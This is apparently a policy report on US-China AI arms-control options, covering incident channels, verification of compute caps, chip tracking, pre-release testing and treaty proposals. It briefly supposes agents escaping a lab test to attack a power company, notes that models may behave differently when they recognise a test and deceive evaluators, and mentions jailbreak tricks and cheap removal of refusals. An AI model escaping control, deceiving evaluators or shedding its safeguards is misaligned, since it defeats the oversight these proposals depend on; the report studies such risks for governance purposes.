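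A crisis channel also depends on the other side answering. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing with authority to talk. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese officials have tended to treat such calls as a favour to withhold when relations are bad, which is when the Americans most want them. A channel for AI would work better if technical staff on permanent duty ran it and could reply without a minister's permission.

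### Why the channel has to reach the labs

In the Cold War, each government owned the weapons it was asked about. Private companies own most AI models, so a government may not know about an accident until a company reports it.

Suppose agents escape from a test at an American lab and break into a power company in Guangdong. The company sees an attack from American servers and reports it to Beijing, which sends a message through the channel. Washington can answer honestly that it ordered no attack, but it can't explain what is happening until it finds the lab the agents came from. The lab then has to search its records, stop the agents and describe their methods so that engineers in Guangdong can find anything the agents left behind.

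In July, OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion five days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, the US government might have spent much of those five days denying an attack that had come from an American company.

Both governments would therefore need labs to report such accidents quickly, and need to know whom to call at each lab. Existing American rules are too slow for this. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and the reports go to the state's emergency office instead of Washington. A lab may also hesitate to report an accident if the details will reach a rival country, because those details could reveal what an unreleased model can do.

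Open-weight models make the problem harder. If someone in a third country uses a copy of Kimi K3 to attack an American hospital, Moonshot has no records to search and can't switch the model off. Even if Beijing truthfully said it didn't know who was responsible, Washington would have no easy way to verify that, particularly since hackers linked to China have used Chinese models themselves.

The channel would be most useful before these models are published. Z.ai gave warnings before releasing GLM-5.3, and a Chinese lab could send similar warnings through the two governments. American hospitals and power companies would then have time to fix their systems before anyone could download the model.

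## How could either side check that the other complies?

Verification, or checking that the other side keeps an agreement, is good enough today for some promises but not for others. Each side can already spot the other's largest data centres from space and test any model whose weights the other publishes. But neither could be sure that the other wasn't training a forbidden model in a hidden or military facility.

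Inspectors need different information for different promises. To check a limit on training compute, they need to know how many chips the other country has, where they are and what they are computing. To check a limit on publishing weights, they need to know how capable a model is before its weights leave the lab. To check a promise to test models before release, they need evidence that the lab tested the same model it released and reported the results honestly.

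### The size of a forbidden training run

Suppose an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in China's draft export rules. An Nvidia H100 can realistically do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, about 40% of its top speed, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip does about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking, they need about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes.

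The table repeats the calculation for runs of other sizes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that treaty drafts have proposed caps between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The last column compares each run with the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide, treating every chip as an H100.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Share of the world's AI chips |
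|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 MW | 1 in 70 |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW | 1 in 700 |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 5,800 | 8 MW | 1 in 3,500 |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | 1 in 70,000 |

The largest Chinese training runs so far have used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so they could grow fivefold before reaching a cap of 10²⁶. American labs have far more chips and would reach it much sooner. Washington would probably want a lower cap for that reason, but a lower cap is harder to police.

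### Finding data centres from outside

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits on about 2,000 square metres but gives off about 10 MW of heat, usually through rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Very few buildings that small have cooling towers. Smaller sites are harder to identify, because a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container.

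Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed every smaller one. This was a single small study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but it suggests that satellite images would probably reveal a 40 MW site and might miss an 8 MW one.

A lab could also hide a larger run by training more slowly. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 400 days on about 7,200 chips, which need only 10 MW. If the cap were 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the run would use five times the allowed compute at a site that satellites could barely detect, though the model might be outdated by the time it was finished.

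Electricity records can help check compliance because AI chips draw power day and night, while most businesses use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power around the clock, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Foreign inspectors would also need the power company's cooperation.

Deliberate concealment makes compliance harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a country could put 100,000 H100s on the sea floor, but that maintaining them would be much easier in an old mine and easier still in an ordinary industrial building. Satellites are most likely to find an underwater site during construction.

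### Counting the chips

Inspectors can follow a new chip from the factory more easily than they can find it later. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need. An agreement could require these companies to register each chip and record every transfer until the chip reaches an approved data centre.

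Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a particular company and another 1.1 million only to China. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. That is 35 times as many as a 10²⁶ FLOP training run needs.

The United States may soon require exporters to keep track of their chips. Congressional leaders have agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act would require a way to tell whether advanced chips sent abroad have been diverted to China. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the act allows inspections, company statements or location signals.

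Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how signal delay can be used to check a chip's location. A trusted server in a known place contacts the chip, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 km there and back, so the chip is at most 750 km away and can't be in mainland China.

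In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has now announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report a chip's location to American auditors. FAI, a think tank that supports the bill, accepts in its paper *The Chip Security Act* that software checks are easier to fake than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they would still deter smugglers, who would have to fake the location of thousands of chips to fill a large data centre.

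Knowing where a chip is doesn't stop anyone from using it. The bill wouldn't let officials switch off a smuggled chip, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) points out. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a chip to confirm it has a valid licence before it can run. Inspections also need to be unpredictable. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that a House committee's version asks only for "periodic" audits, so a company that knew the date could move chips beforehand. The scheme will also need funding. BIS already struggles to enforce its checks because of its small budget and old technology, according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

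These are all American checks on American exports, and Beijing is unlikely to accept them as part of an agreement between equals. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip had a "back door" that would let someone track it or turn it off remotely.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Even a complete register of chips wouldn't show whether a data centre was serving customers or training a forbidden model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to find out. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

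The recording devices would let inspectors compare what a lab says its chips did with what they actually did. The lab declares its work in encrypted form, and a small computer cluster that both sides trust reruns a random sample of it. Suppose 1% of the recorded work belongs to a forbidden run and the cluster reruns 300 pieces. The chance that none of them comes from the forbidden run is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

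A lab could try to leave forbidden work out of the record, so inspectors would also measure power use. If the chips ran at full power for 100 days but the declared work accounts for only 60 of those days, the lab would have to explain the other 40.

The table shows how ready each method was in late 2026.

| Method | What it can show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Works without the other side's consent |
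| Electricity records | Large, steady users of power | Records exist, but foreigners need permission to see them |
| Sales and ownership records | Who owns most chips | Exist, with large gaps |
| Location signals | Roughly where a chip is | Software exists, but no law requires it yet |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites or false declarations | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
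| Network recorders and power sensors | Whether the declared work is true | Small trials |
| Logs made by the chips themselves | What each chip computed | Basic security features exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Foreign inspectors in AI data centres | How many chips there are and how the owner uses them | Proposal only |

The trials use far fewer chips than a frontier data centre. Amodo, a hardware company, is testing network recorders on a single rack of H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team try to defeat its methods on racks of H100s, and the team will publish failures as well as successes, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Both companies hope to supply this technology, so independent results will matter more than their own optimistic claims. Until such methods work, one treaty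 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would make owners switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify.

### Why a compute cap weakens over time

A cap on compute limits capability only as long as labs need about the same compute to reach a given capability. Suppose better methods halve the requirement every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 2 × 10²⁵ in about two years and four months, and the power needed to train it would fall from 40 MW to 8 MW. To keep the same capability out of reach, the parties would have to lower the cap repeatedly, and each lower cap would make violations harder to detect.

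Better chips also make a training run easier to hide. Nvidia's B200 has more than twice the total processing performance of the H100, so a lab would need fewer than half as many B200s for the same run.

A lab can also split a training run across several sites. Six sites with 4,800 chips each could do 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, and each would use less than 7 MW. Distant sites exchange data slowly, which wastes some computing time, but researchers are finding ways to train with less communication. To measure a split run, inspectors would have to add up the computing done by several companies, perhaps in several countries.

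Reinforcement learning is also hard to detect, because much of the compute goes into running the model while it attempts problems, which looks very similar to answering customers. Amodo lists "This compute is only being used for inference and not training" as a claim inspectors might verify (inference means running a trained model). But a data centre that only generated attempts could pass that check while helping to train a forbidden model somewhere else. Inspectors could look for frequent deliveries of new weights, because a model in training keeps changing, while one that serves customers usually stays the same for weeks.

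The parties could count reinforcement learning towards the cap, and they would have to, given how much of it Chinese labs now do. It would be harder to account for models that perform better because they spend longer on each answer, which takes more compute after training but no new training run. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, Daley (2026) still defends training compute as a near-term warning sign because a large run is a visible industrial event, though he doesn't think it will remain a good measure of capability.

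### Limits on publishing weights

If a lab breaks a limit on publishing weights, the violation is public, and foreign evaluators can test the model without going to China. But by then it is too late to recall the weights. Daley makes a similar point about training, saying that inspectors have "information, not a warning" if they find a forbidden run only after the lab has copied the model.

The parties would therefore have to check models before publication. Beijing's registration requirement gives Chinese officials advance notice of a release. They could share that notice and test results with Washington, or let a joint team test the model first.

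Even afterwards, the two sides could disagree about whether a model had exceeded the limit. K3's preliminary ECI score was uncertain enough that either side could have claimed to be right under a limit of 156. A limit based on specific dangerous tasks would be clearer, but the two sides would still have to agree in advance on how many times a model should attempt each task and how many successes were too many. K3, for example, completed UK AISI's simulated network attack only once in ten attempts.

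A lab could also give its weights privately to a foreign customer, which might leave no public trace. Or the weights could appear online anonymously, and the lab could blame a thief. Experts could probably match the weights to the lab's earlier models, but a match wouldn't show whether the leak was deliberate.

Chinese evaluators can't inspect closed American models the way American evaluators can inspect open-weight Chinese ones. That matters little if the agreement covers only publishing weights, since closed labs don't publish them. If it also limited how capable a closed model could be, China would have to rely on American reports or gain access to American labs.

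### Testing before release

For an open model, outsiders can easily confirm that the lab tested the version it released. If the testers record a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, anyone who downloads the model can check that its hash matches.

Users of a closed model see only its answers, so the company could replace the tested model with another without their knowing. Inspectors would need monitoring equipment in the data centre to prove which model was running. Existing chips may not be secure enough to make that proof reliable against a well-resourced state, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a guide to verification by a research institute that favours halting frontier development. The guide also says that models are improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them. A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test. The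 latest version of China's AI safety framework lists models that deceive evaluators as a risk.

Each government could start by testing its own labs' models and sharing the results, which wouldn't require foreign inspectors. Neither government is well placed to do this yet. No federal law requires American labs to tell the government about dangerous capabilities, and CAISI has a yearly budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. CAISI does have some voluntary access to models. Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* reports that by May 2026 CAISI said it had done about 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

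China has more legal authority than the US but spreads it across several agencies. Many of its best technical experts work at private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's models. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public service, but no outside evaluator has a continuing role inside a Chinese lab during training.

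### Smuggled chips, Chinese chips and military projects

Inspectors would start with records that omit smuggled chips. CNAS's middle estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, enough for nearly five simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. On 1 October 2026, American officials arrested a man they accuse of sending China servers worth more than $300 million, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). At about $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $300 million would buy about 7,500 chips, more than enough for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

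Nvidia says the chip diversion that authorities and journalists have found is tiny compared with the computing capacity China already has. That may be true, but an inspector needs to know whether the missing chips are enough for a forbidden training run. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for smuggled chips, because their owners won't declare them if that means confessing to a crime.

Any register based on TSMC and its suppliers would miss chips made in China. Huawei may produce only 4% as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026, but that would still equal 200,000 H100s if Nvidia made the equivalent of 5 million. Inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories, or at least to the data centres that buy from them. Network recorders and power sensors would be especially useful because inspectors could in principle attach them to any company's chips.

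Some of China's compute is in other countries, where data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Those records could help inspectors, but Malaysia or Singapore would have to agree to share them for this purpose.

Military projects are probably the hardest case. Neither government will let the other's inspectors into its defence data centres, and if an agreement exempts those sites, either military could use them for forbidden training. The parties could limit the exemption to a fixed number of chips. For example, 5,000 unmonitored chips could do about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, just below the lower cap. But each side would still have to be confident that the other had no more than 5,000 unmonitored chips, and nobody can prove that a secret site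 doesn't exist. Good chip accounting can at most limit how large a secret project could be.

If one side suspected the other of not complying, it would need to say so before the training run finished. The incident channel announced in September could be used for this, but it still wasn't operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The two governments relied instead on contacts between senior officials.

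### What inspectors would learn

American labs may find thorough inspection as hard to accept as the risk of Chinese cheating. To confirm the size of a training run, inspectors might ask how many chips a lab has, how it connects them, how heavily it uses them and what they are computing. The answers could reveal how the lab trains its models and which data centres also do national-security work. If those training methods leaked to Chinese labs, the American lead would shrink even if both sides obeyed the cap. Chinese labs have secrets too, but those that publish their weights have already disclosed more than American labs have.

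Daley describes how this could undermine an agreement. A country that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of espionage. Better AI adds to that fear because it can infer more from the same data. Daley wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected country check what inspectors collected and kept. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly proposes putting simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centres and analysing the results in a separate data centre that both sides have checked, without revealing the underlying secrets. No one has shown that such a system would work against a determined state.

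The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so someone had to visit suspicious sites, and each visit was also a chance to spy. By early 1963 the Soviets had offered three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to tolerate. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

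An AI agreement could make the same compromise by covering large data centres and published models while leaving out small and military sites. That would still restrict the biggest commercial labs. But after the 1963 test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing nuclear weapons underground for more than 25 years. A similar gap in an AI agreement would give the United States and China a reason to move forbidden training to sites that inspectors couldn't enter.

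## Which arrangements have been proposed, and how would each handle the Chinese labs?

The proposals that would restrain Chinese open-weight labs depend on Beijing's cooperation. Proposals that don't require the two governments to trust each other would do little to stop a lab from publishing its model weights. An agreement covering only dangerous releases would require the least from Beijing, which already has most of the powers it would need to carry it out. Neither government has adopted any of these proposals.

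### An agreement on dangerous releases

Under the narrowest proposal, the US and China would agree on tests for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, and labs would not publish the weights of any model that scored above a set threshold. As a first step toward this, Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper suggest a working group of technical and policy experts that would meet regularly and take advice from leading labs, in The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026). If that went well, the two countries could write shared standards for high-risk open models and later discuss limits on closed ones.

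Loke and Casper think open models are a good place to start coordinating because researchers anywhere can inspect them, so neither side has to take the other's word. But outsiders can usually inspect the weights only after publication, so an agreement would also need tests before release, which require some trust.

Beijing would have selfish reasons to join. Loke and Casper expect that a disaster involving an open model would turn people in both countries against open models, on which much of China's AI strategy depends. Access to the American market is another incentive. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* argues that Washington won't keep letting Chinese models in without security guarantees. In 2025, the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for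 breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Few companies could give such a guarantee alone, but it would be easier to give if the model had passed a test both governments recognised.

The main obstacle is suspicion about motives. Loke and Casper warn that each side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, think Washington shouldn't use safety talks to press China to restrict open models, because Beijing would see this as a covert attempt to hold back its companies. They want each side to share its methods, decide for itself what to do with the other's, and discuss release limits only once there is more trust. They are probably right about Beijing's reaction, but open models may become dangerous before that trust develops.

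Even sharing tests can be risky because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out, working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it. For example, to grade a model's plan for making a virus, testers need to know what a good plan looks like.

Amodei thinks Beijing is most likely to cooperate on biology, but the Biological Weapons Convention offers little to build on. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, notes that the treaty has no proper verification system and that past violations have gone unpunished. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining.

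Another version would delay releases instead of forbidding them. China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes a "defensive catch-up period" whenever a new model crosses a defined threshold above the current state of the art. The United States would accept this rule first and ask Beijing to promise the same if a Chinese model surpassed America's. As written, the rule wouldn't apply to the Chinese labs that matter now, because a model that only matches what American labs already have doesn't cross the threshold. Covering those labs would require comparing each new open model with the best existing open one.

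### A verified slowdown

Amodei has shown some interest in a treaty that would limit AI development itself. In February 2026, he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he still had "a lot of skepticism", but that an agreement to avoid continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it, "at least doesn't seem dead on arrival". He did not go as far as supporting a general slowdown. A ban on continual learning would be hard to apply to open models, because anyone who has the weights can keep training them.

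*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes a broader slowdown that would rely on human inspectors instead of new technology. Choussat and Khoja work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Under their "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading labs of both countries. They could visit data centres, question staff, and read the labs' code, messages and records of computing jobs, but couldn't change anything.

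The inspectors could enforce fairly detailed rules. To prevent AI systems from improving themselves without supervision, they would check whether any of the jobs using the most compute were research into better models. They could also limit how long agents worked on their own. If post-training had made a model much more capable, the governments could forbid the lab from releasing it, including as open weights.

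Beijing would gain a lot from this arrangement because its inspectors would see how labs ahead of China's train their models. Choussat and Khoja reply that those secrets leak anyway, through hackers, spies and staff who change jobs. But Chinese labs are still months behind, and full access would reveal far more. An inspector who reads a lab's code may learn how to train its model, whereas the Russians and Americans to whom Choussat and Khoja compare their inspectors couldn't learn how to build a warhead by counting them at each other's bases.

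If either country refused inspections, Choussat and Khoja would fall back on export controls and sabotage. They also expect political will to appear suddenly, after AI has caused mass unemployment or given many people access to terrible weapons. By then, some of the models responsible might already be online.

### A treaty that caps compute

MIRI's technical governance team has written a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would impose these limits:

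- no training run above 10²⁴ FLOP
- no further training above 10²³ FLOP on models that already exist
- written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector for any run above 10²² FLOP
- no group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility

The limit on chips makes the cap on training hard to evade. If each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, 16 of them would take about five years to do 10²⁴ FLOP.

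The cap is far below the compute used to train frontier models. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the cap, so the leading labs in both countries would have to stop training new models of the kind they now sell. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training, because MIRI's team estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year.

MIRI's team accepts that nobody can stop people from using powerful models whose weights are already online. Its proposed treaty would prevent only large amounts of further training on them. Removing a model's refusals takes much less compute, so Kimi K3 would remain as open to misuse as it is now.

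The treaty would give China equal standing with the United States. The two countries would be the first members of the governing council, which could act only if both agreed, and each could veto the technical staff's decisions. MIRI's team admits that the United States would be giving up its lead. The vetoes could also weaken the treaty. If better methods made the cap too high, the technical director could lower it for 30 days, but either country could then block the change.

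The larger problem is that neither government wants such a halt, which might last for decades. MIRI's team conceded in 2025 that neither country was worried enough to accept it, so the team suggests starting with measures that build confidence and make AI development easier to scrutinize.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. If one country came close to building an AI that threatened another's security, the other could sabotage the project, for instance with a cyberattack. Knowing this, neither would try to build one. The three authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

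This arrangement might suit Beijing better than Washington, because China is behind and could use it to slow the United States even if it couldn't take the lead. Neither side would have to sign anything or admit inspectors.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds deterrence promising because both sides would slow down, but doubts that it could do more than delay AI progress. Deterrence could escalate into a military conflict. If labs became very good at resisting hackers and other saboteurs, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would make it dangerously unstable. A country might also mistake an accident like the Hugging Face intrusion for sabotage.

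Sabotage is of little use against labs that publish their weights. An attack can interrupt training, but after publication there is no single data centre to attack. The threat of sabotage could even encourage labs to publish, because spreading copies would protect a model from being lost. Washington is also unlikely to risk a conflict with China to stop a startup from releasing a model that is months behind the frontier, even if that model could help criminals.

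### Keeping the lead and negotiating later, if at all

Trump doesn't want an agreement that would slow American labs. After the September summit, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and put the American lead at a year or more, according to CBS News. That is longer than most test-based estimates. Anthropic is more open to talks, but it wants to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months first.

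Safety is one reason to want American labs ahead. Anthropic notes that by 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models, when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards.

But those figures are also a reason to want an agreement. A longer American lead would only give defenders more time; it wouldn't make DeepSeek's models safer or keep them offline. Meanwhile, Beijing would have no reason to restrain its labs and some reason to help them catch up.

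### China's own proposals

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and China published an action plan that encouraged countries to share open-source AI and help poorer countries develop their own. The plan also called for risk testing and for countries to share information about threats. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* mentions 5,000 training places in connection with the organization.

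Developing countries have good reason to like this offer, since nobody can cut off a model they run on their own computers. But it would not slow China's labs down, because the plan's safety language sets no limit on what they may train or publish. Sharing open models more widely would also make such a limit harder to agree on later. The Trump administration is very unlikely to join, given its hostility to global governance. The organisation could still be useful if Washington and Beijing agreed on release tests by themselves, because China could then persuade other members to adopt them. Many of those governments would be more likely to listen to Beijing than to Washington.

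### Comparing the proposals

The table shows whether each proposal would bind labs that publish weights, whether it would still work if one large party defected, and whether it needs trust that doesn't exist yet.

| Proposal | Binds labs that publish? | Survives a large defector? | Needs new trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on dangerous releases | Yes, if Beijing enforces them | No, since one release is enough to spread a capability | Some, in the other side's tests |
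| Whole-lab inspection | Yes, at the labs inspected | Only while the defector is well behind | A lot, since rivals see each other's secrets |
| Compute treaty | Yes for new training, but not for weights already online | Perhaps, if the others cut off its chips | A lot, and for decades |
| Threat of sabotage | Only before publication | Yes, unless the defector can resist sabotage | None, but each side must judge the other's limits correctly |
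| Keeping the lead | No | Yes, since there is no promise to break | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No | Yes, since it sets no limits | Little |

Any of the three agreements in the table would collapse if the United States or China left, but the harm to the country that had complied would depend on the agreement. Under limits on releases, both countries would have kept training, so the complying country would mainly lose some customers. Under a compute treaty, it might end up years behind a rival that had secretly kept training. A release agreement is therefore the safest of the three to try with an untrusted country.

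### A dangerous model under two of the designs

Suppose a lab in Hangzhou builds a model and plans to publish its weights. Chinese and American testers both conclude that the model would help someone with little training make a dangerous virus.

Under a release agreement, Beijing would learn of a planned release first, when the lab registered it with MOFCOM. American testers would then need access to the model. The lab could send them the weights, but it might fear a leak. The Americans could instead send their test to China, but that would reveal dangerous knowledge. Or they could test the model through an API, which would avoid both problems but limit what they could measure.

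Only Beijing could stop the release, by refusing an export licence, but it isn't clear who in Beijing would decide. In both countries, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the people who know most about testing models often lack authority, and the officials with authority can't evaluate the models. At least eight Chinese ministries and other bodies, including the army, have a stake. If they disagreed, the lab might publish the model before they reached a decision. The agreement should therefore require the lab to wait until a named agency approves the release.

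The lab could still sell access to the model through an API, with filters for dangerous requests, or remove the biological knowledge and apply again. If Beijing let the release go ahead anyway, Washington could put the lab on the Entity List or restrict American companies that hosted the model, but neither step would remove the weights from the internet.

Under MIRI's treaty, both governments would know about the model before training began. If it needed more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the lab couldn't lawfully train it. If better methods had cut the requirement to 5 × 10²³, the lab would have to show the treaty's technical staff its code and data in advance, and the American inspector could block the run.

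If the danger appeared only during training, the technical staff could examine the unfinished model and order a pause. But Beijing could veto that order, just as Washington could if the lab were American. So the treaty would give Washington firm control over whether a Chinese training run started, but not over whether it finished. A veto would at least warn the Americans that the treaty was failing before the lab published the model.

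### If a lab in a third country publishes instead

Labs outside the United States and China also publish weights. Mistral, in France, does so for many of its models, and Swiss public institutions released Apertus in 2025. None of these labs is close to the frontier. MIRI's team estimated in 2025 that if the United States and China both stopped, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

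It might take less time, because a lab can start from another lab's weights. In 2025, researchers in the United Arab Emirates built K2 Think on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Each strong Chinese release also gives labs in other countries a better starting point.

If one of these labs published a model as dangerous as the one from Hangzhou, neither government could stop it under a release agreement between Washington and Beijing. The Hangzhou lab would then argue that its own model added little danger and that it was losing users for no benefit. It would have a good case, particularly if the agreement compared new models with existing open ones, so one outside release could raise the limit for everyone.

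Washington and Beijing would do better to bring other countries in before this happened. They have leverage, since most such labs need American chips and some build on Chinese models. But France, for example, would resent rules written by two larger powers without it, and would probably want a say in the tests.

Members of MIRI's treaty would deny AI chips to non-members, then impose sanctions, and might finally sabotage a project they considered dangerous. These measures would be hard to justify against the first labs they would affect. Training Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. That is six times the treaty's cap, though nobody considers the model a threat. Switzerland would have to give up such projects or lose its supply of chips.

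Some defences work no matter who publishes the model. Goldsmith wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on common standards under which companies and laboratories that make biological material to order would screen for dangerous agents. He also wants the two countries to exchange intelligence about people working on harmful biological models online. With screening in place, someone who had downloaded a dangerous model would still have trouble getting the material to make a virus.
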